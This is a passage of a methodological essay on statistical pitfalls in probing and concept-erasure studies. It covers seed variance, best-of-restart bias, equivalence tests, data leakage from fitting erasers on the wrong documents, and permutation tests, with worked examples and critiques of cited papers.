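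Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initialisation and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all had a marked effect on the benchmark results used to compare learning algorithms. Ideally, a researcher would repeat the hyperparameter search in every run, but this takes a lot of computation. They showed that an imperfect estimate, which needs 51 times less computation, comes closer to the ideal one when it varies more of the other sources. They considered this counterintuitive, since extra sources of variation make the individual results more scattered. However, the runs also have less in common, so more of their errors cancel in the average.

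A probe's penalty and layer are hyperparameters. If the researcher chose them once using all 200 documents, every seed uses the same values, so the spread between seeds doesn't include the uncertainty about that choice.

### Measured differences between fits

Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, measured variation between fits separately from variation between patients. They trained linear probes on representations of chest CT scans to predict 221 diagnoses recorded in patients' health records. They fitted each probe 20 times on the same training data, starting from different initial weights, and tested it on 2,612 scans from 2,223 patients. Training used early stopping and almost no regularization penalty, so even linear probes differed between fits.

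AUROC varied little between fits. For most diagnoses, the 95% interval for the average AUROC across fits was about ±0.001, which implies a standard deviation between fits of roughly 0.002. One of the less stable probes, for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, had an interval from 0.716 to 0.722, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.006.

To measure variation between patients, Wu and colleagues resampled the patients without refitting the probes. The AUROC averaged over all 221 diagnoses was 0.709, with an interval from 0.699 to 0.718. This interval is much wider than most of the intervals across fits, even though an average over many diagnoses should vary less than the AUROC for a single diagnosis.

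Leukaemia allows a fairer comparison because both kinds of uncertainty can be calculated for the same diagnosis. Only 62 of the test scans were positive. The average AUROC was 0.562, with an interval across the 20 fits of 0.561 to 0.563. A standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC, which treats the scans as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.038 and an interval of 0.49 to 0.64. This wider interval includes 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance, so it is uncertain whether the probe does better than chance, even though the interval across fits is entirely above 0.5.

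The same problem affects comparisons. The leukaemia probes on CT-CLIP, an earlier image model, reached an AUROC of 0.602, with an interval across fits from 0.600 to 0.605. The two intervals are far apart, yet the difference of 0.04 is only about as large as the sampling error of either AUROC. Because both probes classified the same scans, a proper comparison would resample the patients and recompute the difference each time. Wu and colleagues did this for the average over all diagnoses and found that their representation scored 0.047 higher, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.056.

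Probes with less training data vary more. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to monitor a language model for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. The training sets contained between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. For each size, Checkervarty drew eight sets from a pool of about 600 and fitted a probe to each. In one experiment, the standard deviations of AUROC between draws ranged from 0.004 to 0.016 at 590 conversations.

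These figures don't measure seed variance alone, because the training conversations also changed between fits. But if the draws were without replacement, any two training sets of 590 shared at least 580 conversations, so much of the spread probably came from the fitting. The probes averaged their per-token outputs using learned weights and were trained with early stopping, so the argument for a single best solution doesn't apply to them.

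Variation of this size matters when a study looks for small improvements. Checkervarty counted a probe as still improving if doubling the training data raised its AUROC by more than 0.01. With eight draws per size, the gain between neighbouring sizes had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, so the estimated point at which a probe stopped improving could move by one step. The study also fitted a curve to each set of results to estimate how many conversations a probe needed for half of its total gain. Across 383 curves, noise between draws accounted for about a fifth of the variance in this estimate (on a log scale). The language model, the prompt and the model that wrote the conversations together accounted for less than a tenth.

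The variation between draws doesn't include variation in the test data, which was again larger. For one evaluation set of 136 conversations, with an average AUROC of about 0.93, the approximation used for leukaemia gives a standard error of roughly 0.023, although it doesn't account for the conversations coming in pairs. The largest standard deviation between draws was 0.016, which gives a standard error of 0.006 for the mean of eight draws.

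### The seed of the language model

Variation between training seeds matters for a claim about a family of language models, but not for a claim about one released model. If a researcher claims that models with a certain architecture and training corpus represent a concept in their middle layers, one released model gives her a sample size of one, however many probes she trains on it.

In 2021, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released the MultiBERTs to make such claims testable. These are 25 versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the models and the test examples. It resembles the bootstrap for crossed templates and entities, because every model classifies the same test examples.

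With M language models and S probe seeds for each, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

V_data + V_model/M + V_seed/(MS),

where V_model is the variance between training runs of the language model. Suppose that its standard deviation is 0.015. Five probe seeds on one language model give a standard error of 0.018 for the accuracy of the family. One probe seed on each of five language models gives 0.012 with the same number of probes. Most developers release only one training run of each model, so researchers usually can't estimate V_model and have to limit their claim to the model they studied.

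### Reporting the best of several restarts

Some researchers train a probe from several initialisations and report the highest score. This score estimates how accurate the best of that many runs is, so it rises with the number of runs. The average score estimates how accurate a typical run is.

If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of three is on average 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.006, so taking the highest score adds about 0.005 to the accuracy. The last column of the table assumes that erasure has removed every trace of the concept, so the average accuracy over many studies is exactly 0.50.

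| Restarts | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Average best accuracy after a perfect erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.509 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.511 |

Taking the best of twenty restarts would produce almost all of the 0.012 excess in the running example even if erasure left no trace. Unequal numbers of restarts also distort comparisons between erasure methods. If one method is tested with the best of ten probes and another with the best of three, probe accuracy will appear about 0.004 higher after the first method even if the two are equally good.

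The average is the better summary for most probing claims, such as the claim that a concept is more accessible in one layer than in another. The maximum makes sense when the claim is about the strongest attack. According to Akbari and colleagues, concept erasure is meant to protect against all adversaries, and an adversary can restart training as often as she likes and keep the best probe. Suppose three multilayer probes have accuracies of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.62 because two of them got stuck early in training. Their average of 0.54 understates the risk that an adversary could recover the concept. If the third probe also reaches 0.62 on new documents, the concept is recoverable.

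Strong attacks are especially important for nonlinear erasure because the theory doesn't guarantee the outcome of a real training run. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress activations into a form that doesn't depend on the concept, and a second to reconstruct the original activations from the compressed form and the concept label. They prove that the erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed form is exactly independent of the concept, but note that training on a finite sample may not reach these conditions. Evidence that a particular erasure worked therefore comes from tests on held-out data, including nonlinear probes, and a weak probe would make the erasure look better than it is.

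The highest score still overstates the accuracy of the probe that achieved it. Part of the difference between restarts would persist on new documents, and the rest is due to chance variation in the test documents. If half of the seed variance would persist, the best of three restarts scores about 0.005 above the mean, but its expected accuracy on new documents is about 0.0025 above the mean. After a perfect erasure, none of the difference between restarts would persist on new documents.

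To avoid this bias, the researcher can choose the restart on documents that she doesn't use for the final score. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, she sets aside 20 of the 180 training documents, trains three probes on the other 160 and keeps the one that does best on the 20. She then tests only that probe on the held-out fold. Each document is still used for testing once, with a probe that was chosen without it, and she can compute the clustered standard error as before. The result estimates the accuracy of the whole attack, including the choice of restart.

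Selecting a restart on only 20 validation documents often gives the wrong one. Suppose the true accuracies of the restarts have a standard deviation of 0.006, and measuring each on 20 documents adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.011. The chosen probe is then on average about 0.0024 more accurate than a typical one, roughly half the 0.005 gain from a perfect choice. More validation documents would improve the choice but leave fewer for training, which could weaken the attack by more than the better choice strengthens it. Selection is more useful when some restarts fail completely, because 20 documents are usually enough to tell an accuracy of 0.62 from one of 0.50.

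Training a nonlinear eraser also depends on a random seed. Akbari and colleagues train a sequence of networks because they expect a single round of optimisation to end at a poor solution, but a second run of the whole procedure could still remove more or less of the concept. LEACE avoids this variation because it computes its edit directly. To evaluate a nonlinear erasure method, a researcher should therefore train several erasers, attack each with several probes, record the strongest attack's score for each eraser, and average those scores. This matches the attacker's situation, since an attacker can choose the probe but not the data owner's eraser.

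## Testing whether a concept has been erased

In the running example, the accuracy of 0.512 after erasure is 2.4 naive standard errors above 0.50, so the researcher would conclude that part of the concept remains. If errors cluster as strongly as they did before the erasure, the design effect of 5.9 raises the standard error from 0.005 to 0.0121. The accuracy is then only 1.0 standard errors above 0.50, and a complete erasure would produce a score at least this high in about one study in six. (The section on clustered standard errors supposed weaker clustering after erasure and got 0.0071. We use the more cautious value here, and assume for now that she fitted the eraser on other documents.)

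The data therefore don't show whether the erasure worked. If a non-significant result counted as proof of erasure, researchers could claim erasure more easily by using less data. With 20 documents, the standard error would be 0.038, and the researcher would usually miss a leak of five percentage points.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test requires evidence that the concept is gone. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference from the chance accuracy of 0.50 that she would call negligible. Her null hypothesis is that the true accuracy differs from 0.50 by at least δ. She runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against accuracies of 0.50 + δ or more and one against accuracies of 0.50 − δ or less, and claims equivalence only if she rejects both.

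This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because the true accuracy can't be too high and too low at once, so only one of the two rejections can be a mistake. Here the interval is

0.512 ± 1.645 × 0.0121,

or about 0.492 to 0.532. It supports the claim that the accuracy is within five points of chance, but not that it is within two.

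The lower limit matters because a probe that is reliably wrong also reveals the concept. An attacker only has to reverse its predictions.

The researcher has to choose the margin before she sees the result. Otherwise she could look at the upper limit of 0.532 and pick a margin of 0.035 so that the study passes. She could set the margin in advance as a share of the original signal. Before erasure the probes scored 0.30 above chance, so a margin of 0.03 requires the eraser to remove at least 90% of that excess. Her study narrowly fails this test because its upper limit is 0.032 above chance.

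A better way is to ask what an attacker could do with the remaining accuracy. Suppose all 50 tokens of a document have the same label, and an attacker classifies each token and takes a majority vote. If the probe is right on 52% of tokens and its errors are independent, the vote is right for about 61% of documents. Correlated errors make the vote less effective, but a leak that seems negligible for one token may still matter for a whole document. Readers may disagree with the margin, so the researcher should report the interval as well as the verdict.

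### How many documents it takes to find a small leak

With 50 tokens per document and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error of probe accuracy near chance is about 0.172/√D for D documents. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 2.49 standard errors. If the erasure is perfect, an equivalence test with a margin of 2.93 standard errors has an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

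| Leak or margin | Documents needed to detect a leak of this size | Documents needed to show equivalence within this margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 70 | 100 |
| 2 points | 460 | 630 |
| 1 point | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 points | 7,300 | 10,100 |

With 200 documents, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a three-point leak. If the true accuracy is 0.512, she has only a 26% chance of detecting the leak. She also could not realistically have shown equivalence within two points, since even an observed accuracy of exactly 0.500 would only just have passed. Taking more tokens from each document would reduce the required number of documents by at most 15%.

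Real data rarely fit such formulas exactly, but power can also be estimated by simulation. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for comparisons between two probes. It repeatedly draws part of the test data and applies McNemar's test, which considers only the rows that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. The share of significant results is the estimated power, and the target is at least 0.8. This method treats rows as independent. To adapt it to erasure with dependent rows, a researcher can add a small known difference between the classes to the erased activations, then repeatedly draw whole documents, retrain the probe and count how often the test detects the difference.

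Zhu and colleagues also recommend training set sizes using a theoretical bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one, but they miscount the probe's possible settings. A probe with 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values has (2³²)^4,097 settings, and they use 2³² × 4,097. For 65,536 training rows they get a bound of 0.039. With the correct count the bound is greater than 1, so it places no limit on the accuracy. The recommended sizes did give a power above 0.8 in their experiments, but the bound doesn't explain why.

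### Why accuracy can fall below chance

So far we have assumed that the eraser came from other documents. Suppose instead that the researcher fits a linear eraser to all 200 documents and then cross-validates a probe on the edited activations. The eraser makes the average activation of the two classes equal over the whole data set. Let d_train be the difference between the class averages in the nine training folds, and d_test the difference in the test fold. If every fold has the same share of positive rows, then

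0.9 d_train + 0.1 d_test = 0,

and so

d_test = −9 d_train.

Any chance difference between the class means in the training folds (d_train) is reversed in the test fold (d_test), where it is nine times as large. A logistic probe with weights w that fits the training data better than a constant guess must have w · d_train > 0, because its loss is convex. Then w · d_test is negative, so the probe scores positive test rows lower on average than negative ones.

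The effect can be large. Take a probe whose weights are simply d_train, and suppose that the n rows are independent and the activations have p dimensions of noise with equal variance. Its expected accuracy in K-fold cross-validation is about

Φ(−√((K − 1)p/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ten folds, 10,000 rows and 100 dimensions, this is Φ(−0.3) ≈ 0.38. With 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.03. If the researcher had fitted her eraser in this way, an accuracy of 0.512 could be a sign of a substantial leak.

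Brain researchers have met the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained classifiers to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scans contained other information about gender. A common method is to regress every brain measurement on brain size, using all participants, and keep only the part that brain size can't predict. When they did this before cross-validation, the classifiers did significantly worse than chance in every analysis of one type of scan data and in some analyses of the other.

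They then repeated the procedure on simulated noise. Accuracy fell as they added features and as they strengthened the correlation between the confound and the target. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, the classifier got every case wrong. A perfect correlation makes the regression equivalent to subtracting each class's average, so the derivation above applies directly, and the formula also predicts practically zero accuracy.

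Snoek and colleagues' remedy is to fit the regression on the training folds only and apply it to the test fold. This brought accuracy back to chance on the simulated noise and to plausible values above chance on the scans. They suspect that the bias affected earlier research. A 2013 study used a regression on the whole data set to remove the influence of reaction times and could no longer decode the rule participants were following. A later study that controlled for reaction times in another way decoded it in many brain areas, so the earlier null result may have come from the correction.

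Careful experimental design doesn't prevent the problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so both conditions average 15. If cross-validation leaves out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three runs, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the run left out, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The classifier gets both trials wrong in every other fold too, so its accuracy is 0%.

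### Separate documents for the eraser, the probe and the test

Fitting the confound regression within folds works because the confound and the target are different variables. In concept erasure they are the same variable, and fitting the eraser on the training folds causes the opposite problem.

The eraser has equalised the class averages in the same rows that the probe trains on, so a logistic probe can't improve on a constant guess in those rows, and training leaves its weights at zero. The probe then gives every row in the held-out fold the same score, so its accuracy with balanced labels is 0.50 however much of the concept remains in new documents.

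A considerable amount of the concept can remain, because the eraser only estimates the direction that separates the classes. Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions of independent noise with equal variance, and the best linear probe predicts the concept with an accuracy of 0.80. An eraser estimates the direction from 5,000 independent rows and removes it. The class averages in those rows are now identical, but in new data a small difference remains along other directions. An attacker with enough new labelled rows could use that difference to reach an accuracy of about 0.555.

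The researcher therefore needs separate documents for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe. She can still test on every document by rotating the roles. In each of ten rounds, she tests on 20 documents, fits an eraser on 90 of the others and trains the probe on the remaining 90 after applying the eraser. The resulting accuracy is an average over ten erasers, each fitted on only 90 documents, so it measures the erasure procedure rather than any single eraser. If she plans to release a particular eraser, she has to train and test the probe on documents she didn't use to fit that eraser.

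Görgen and colleagues recommend checking an analysis by running it unchanged on data for which the right answer is known. To check an erasure test, the researcher can give the documents random labels and repeat everything, including fitting the eraser. Accuracy should average 0.50 over many repetitions. This check would catch an eraser fitted on all the documents, but not one fitted on the same documents as the probe, which always leads to 0.50. To catch the second mistake, the researcher needs a case with a known leak, such as an eraser fitted on only ten documents. If accuracy is still at chance in that case, the analysis can't detect leaks.

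### A permutation test that refits the probe

Even with separate documents, the clustered standard error misses the dependence between folds, which raised the true standard error by 28% in the earlier example of a probe with nothing to learn. A permutation test avoids the need for a formula by producing the distribution of scores that would arise without any leak:

1. Compute the cross-validated accuracy with the real labels and grouped folds.
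2. Shuffle the labels in a way that respects the documents.
3. Assign the folds again, retrain every probe on the shuffled labels and recompute the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 999 times.

The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled accuracies at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

How to shuffle depends on the labels. If all tokens of a document have the same label, as with the sentiment of a review, the researcher shuffles the 200 document labels and gives each token the new label of its document. Shuffling the 10,000 row labels separately would give tokens from the same document different labels. The shuffled accuracies would then vary about as little as the naive standard error implies, and 0.512 would again appear significant. With very few documents, the test can't produce a small p-value. Six documents, three of them positive, allow only 20 arrangements,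 so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

If labels vary within a document, as with parts of speech, the researcher can swap whole label sequences between documents of equal length. Neighbouring tokens often share a label and have similar activations, and swapping whole sequences preserves these runs of labels. Shuffling labels individually within a document would break up the runs and usually make the shuffled accuracies vary too little. If the documents differ in length, the researcher can rotate each document's label sequence by a random number of tokens, moving labels that run off the end back to the start. Rotation keeps each document's share of positive labels, so it only tests for information that distinguishes tokens within the same document.

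Exchanging sequences also preserves any link between a token's label and its position. If the activations encode position, the shuffled accuracies will be above 0.50 on average, and the test will detect only information beyond position. An attacker could also use position to predict the label, so the researcher should report the average of the shuffled accuracies next to the p-value.

With ten folds, 999 permutations require almost 10,000 probes. Ridge regression makes this much faster. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses the fact that the predictions of a ridge probe are linear in the labels. If y holds the labels, coded as +1 and −1, the held-out predictions are

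û = Πy.

The matrix Π depends on the activations, the penalty and the folds, but not on the labels, so one matrix serves for every shuffle as long as the folds stay the same. Row i of Π is

xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where xᵢ is the activation vector of row i and X contains the rows outside its fold, with zeros in Π for the rows inside it. For 2,000 rows with 2,048 activations each, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to compute Π and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 permutations. Refitting the probe separately each time would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. Logistic probes don't have this shortcut.

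Braun also compared the permutation test with a bootstrap that keeps the fitted probe fixed. Both were used to detect whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training, by testing whether a probe could distinguish them from questions the model had not seen. On simulated activations with no such difference, the fixed-probe bootstrap rejected the true null hypothesis between 3.0% and 8.7% of the time, depending on the condition, and the permutation test between 2.0% and 2.5%, against a nominal level of 5%. One would expect this pattern if the bootstrap misses variation from training the probe, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had only 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so a test with a true rate of 5% would often show 2% or 8%. In other simulations by Braun, a version of the permutation test rejected up to 8.3% of the time. Braun could shuffle the labels of individual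 activation vectors because each question supplied only one, but this would be a mistake if each document supplied vectors for many tokens.

Refitting the probe on each shuffle doesn't make a permutation test valid if the shuffle ignores dependence between rows. In the brain-decoding study *Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading*, researchers retrained a classifier on shuffled labels 1,000 times to test whether it could distinguish attention from imagery. They warn that slow drift in the scanner signal may have made trials of the same task resemble one another, which would inflate the accuracy. Shuffling individual trials breaks the link between task and time, so the shuffled accuracies would not include this inflation and the p-value would be too small.

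A permutation test also leaves out variation in anything that stays fixed during the shuffling. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe's score and initially treated it as known. In four tests on real models, the standard deviation of that baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. Including this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A researcher who subtracts a control probe's score from her probe's accuracy should therefore retrain the control in every permutation as well.

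The standard deviation of the shuffled accuracies can also replace the clustered standard error in equivalence testing, because accuracy varies about as much with a small leak as with none. If that standard deviation were 0.015, the 90% interval would widen to 0.487–0.537.

### Choosing the layer on the same scores

Researchers often probe every layer of a model and report the best one. This inflates the score, as reporting the best of several restarts does. Suppose a researcher erases a concept completely from each of 32 layers. If the layers' accuracies were independent, each with a standard error of 0.0121, the highest would be 0.525 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their accuracies tend to be positively correlated. If the correlation were 0.9 between all pairs of layers, the highest accuracy would be 0.508 on average.

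Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They trained probes to predict whether the code that a language model was writing would pass its tests, and they chose the best layer using the same held-out scores that they reported. They also fault their permutation test for shuffling labels without refitting the probes, and their bootstrap over programming problems for merging repeated draws of the same problem. Merging repeated draws keeps about 63% of the problems, each counted once, which makes the standard error of an average about 24% too small. They therefore make no claims of significance or equivalence from these estimates. In one comparison with 19 problems, the AUROC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for a simple measure of the model's own confidence, a gap too small to support any conclusion.

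The permutation test can account for the choice of layer. In each permutation, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 32 layers, retrains the probes and records the highest accuracy across layers. She then compares the highest accuracy under the real labels with these maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlation between layers. Alternatively, she can choose the layer using documents that she leaves out of the final score.

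### Distance from the majority baseline in recent papers

Erasure papers usually compare a probe's accuracy with the share of the most common label. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, report the difference in percentage points. Their method edits activations in small steps, moving each one only in directions in which similar unedited activations vary. After erasure, they train a new nonlinear probe and count the concept as reduced to chance if the probe's accuracy is within 0.5 points of the most common label's share.

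They tested the methods on three concepts in 13 language models, with 2,400 test rows in each of the 39 settings. They also measured how much each erasure damaged other information, and compared methods under fixed limits on that damage. With a limit of three points, their best variant could be used in 37 settings and reached chance in 32, with an average distance from chance of 0.0 points. LEACE left the probe an average of 18.6 points above the baseline. The main results tables include no intervals.

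A gap of 18.6 points is far too large to be sampling error, but a threshold of 0.5 points is much too small to resolve with this data. With balanced labels and 2,400 independent test rows, the standard error is about 1.0 point. Even after a perfect erasure, a probe that guesses both labels equally often would score within 0.5 points of chance only 38% of the time. The image tests of the method used only 300 test images per setting, so their standard error can reach 2.9 points.

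Two things could explain why so many results are this close to the baseline. A probe that finds nothing may predict the majority label for every row, which puts its accuracy exactly at the baseline. Avitan and colleagues also evaluate each step of an erasure on the test rows and report the step closest to chance within the damage limit. If the true leak were 1 point at every step, a single measurement would fall within 0.5 points of chance about 24% of the time, and choosing the closest of many steps would make this more likely. Choosing the step on validation data and then testing only that step would avoid the problem. The eraser and the new probes are also trained on the same rows, so the probes may find less than an attacker with fresh rows would.

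The majority share can also be the wrong baseline. If 56% of rows have the more common label and a probe guesses each label in proportion to its frequency, its expected accuracy is 0.56² + 0.44² ≈ 0.507, about five points below the majority share. A real leak could then raise the probe's accuracy by five points and still leave it apparently at chance. Balanced accuracy avoids this ambiguity, as does comparing the accuracy with shuffled accuracies from the same kind of probe.

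Simai and colleagues describe an accuracy of around 56% at predicting gender as approximately random chance. At that level, their method keeps about 74% accuracy at predicting profession, compared with 56% and 61% for two versions of an earlier method. These gaps are large, but the main comparison gives no interval for the gender accuracy, so readers can't tell how much gender information might remain. For activations from three other language models, they compare the methods at gender accuracies of about 57%, 58% and 63%. These comparisons show which method preserves more information about profession when gender accuracy is similar, but they don't establish whether the gender information is gone.

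### Results apply only to the probes tried

The choice of probe can change whether a concept appears to have been erased. After LEACE, the activations of one class may still vary more than those of the other along some directions, and a nonlinear probe can use this. Avitan and colleagues therefore added a second step to remove the two largest differences in variance. A nonlinear probe still scored 14.8 points above the majority share for gender and 11.5 points above it for the safety of a response, but for sycophancy it scored 0.563, against a majority share of 0.560. With only a linear probe, all three erasures would have appeared successful.

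The way a probe is trained also matters, because some linear rules can exceed majority-class accuracy after LEACE, although Avitan and colleagues write that no linear classifier can. Suppose that both classes have an average of 0 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one class and 2 in the other. A logistic probe can't use this difference, since no linear score has a lower logistic loss than a constant guess. But a rule that assigns every value above 1 to the more variable class correctly classifies 31% of that class and 98% of the less variable one, an accuracy of 0.64 with balanced labels. Görgen and colleagues also found that linear classifiers can pick up differences in variance. An attacker who searches for the most accurate threshold could therefore detect a concept that a logistic probe misses.

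Simai and colleagues report a permutation test that doesn't depend on a particular classifier. It uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent. With finite data, the test detects some kinds of dependence more easily than others, so a non-significant result doesn't prove independence.

A claim of erasure should therefore specify the type of probe, its training method, the number of training documents and the highest accuracy compatible with the data. In the running example, the researcher could report with 95% confidence that logistic probes trained on 180 documents of this kind have an expected accuracy below 0.532.
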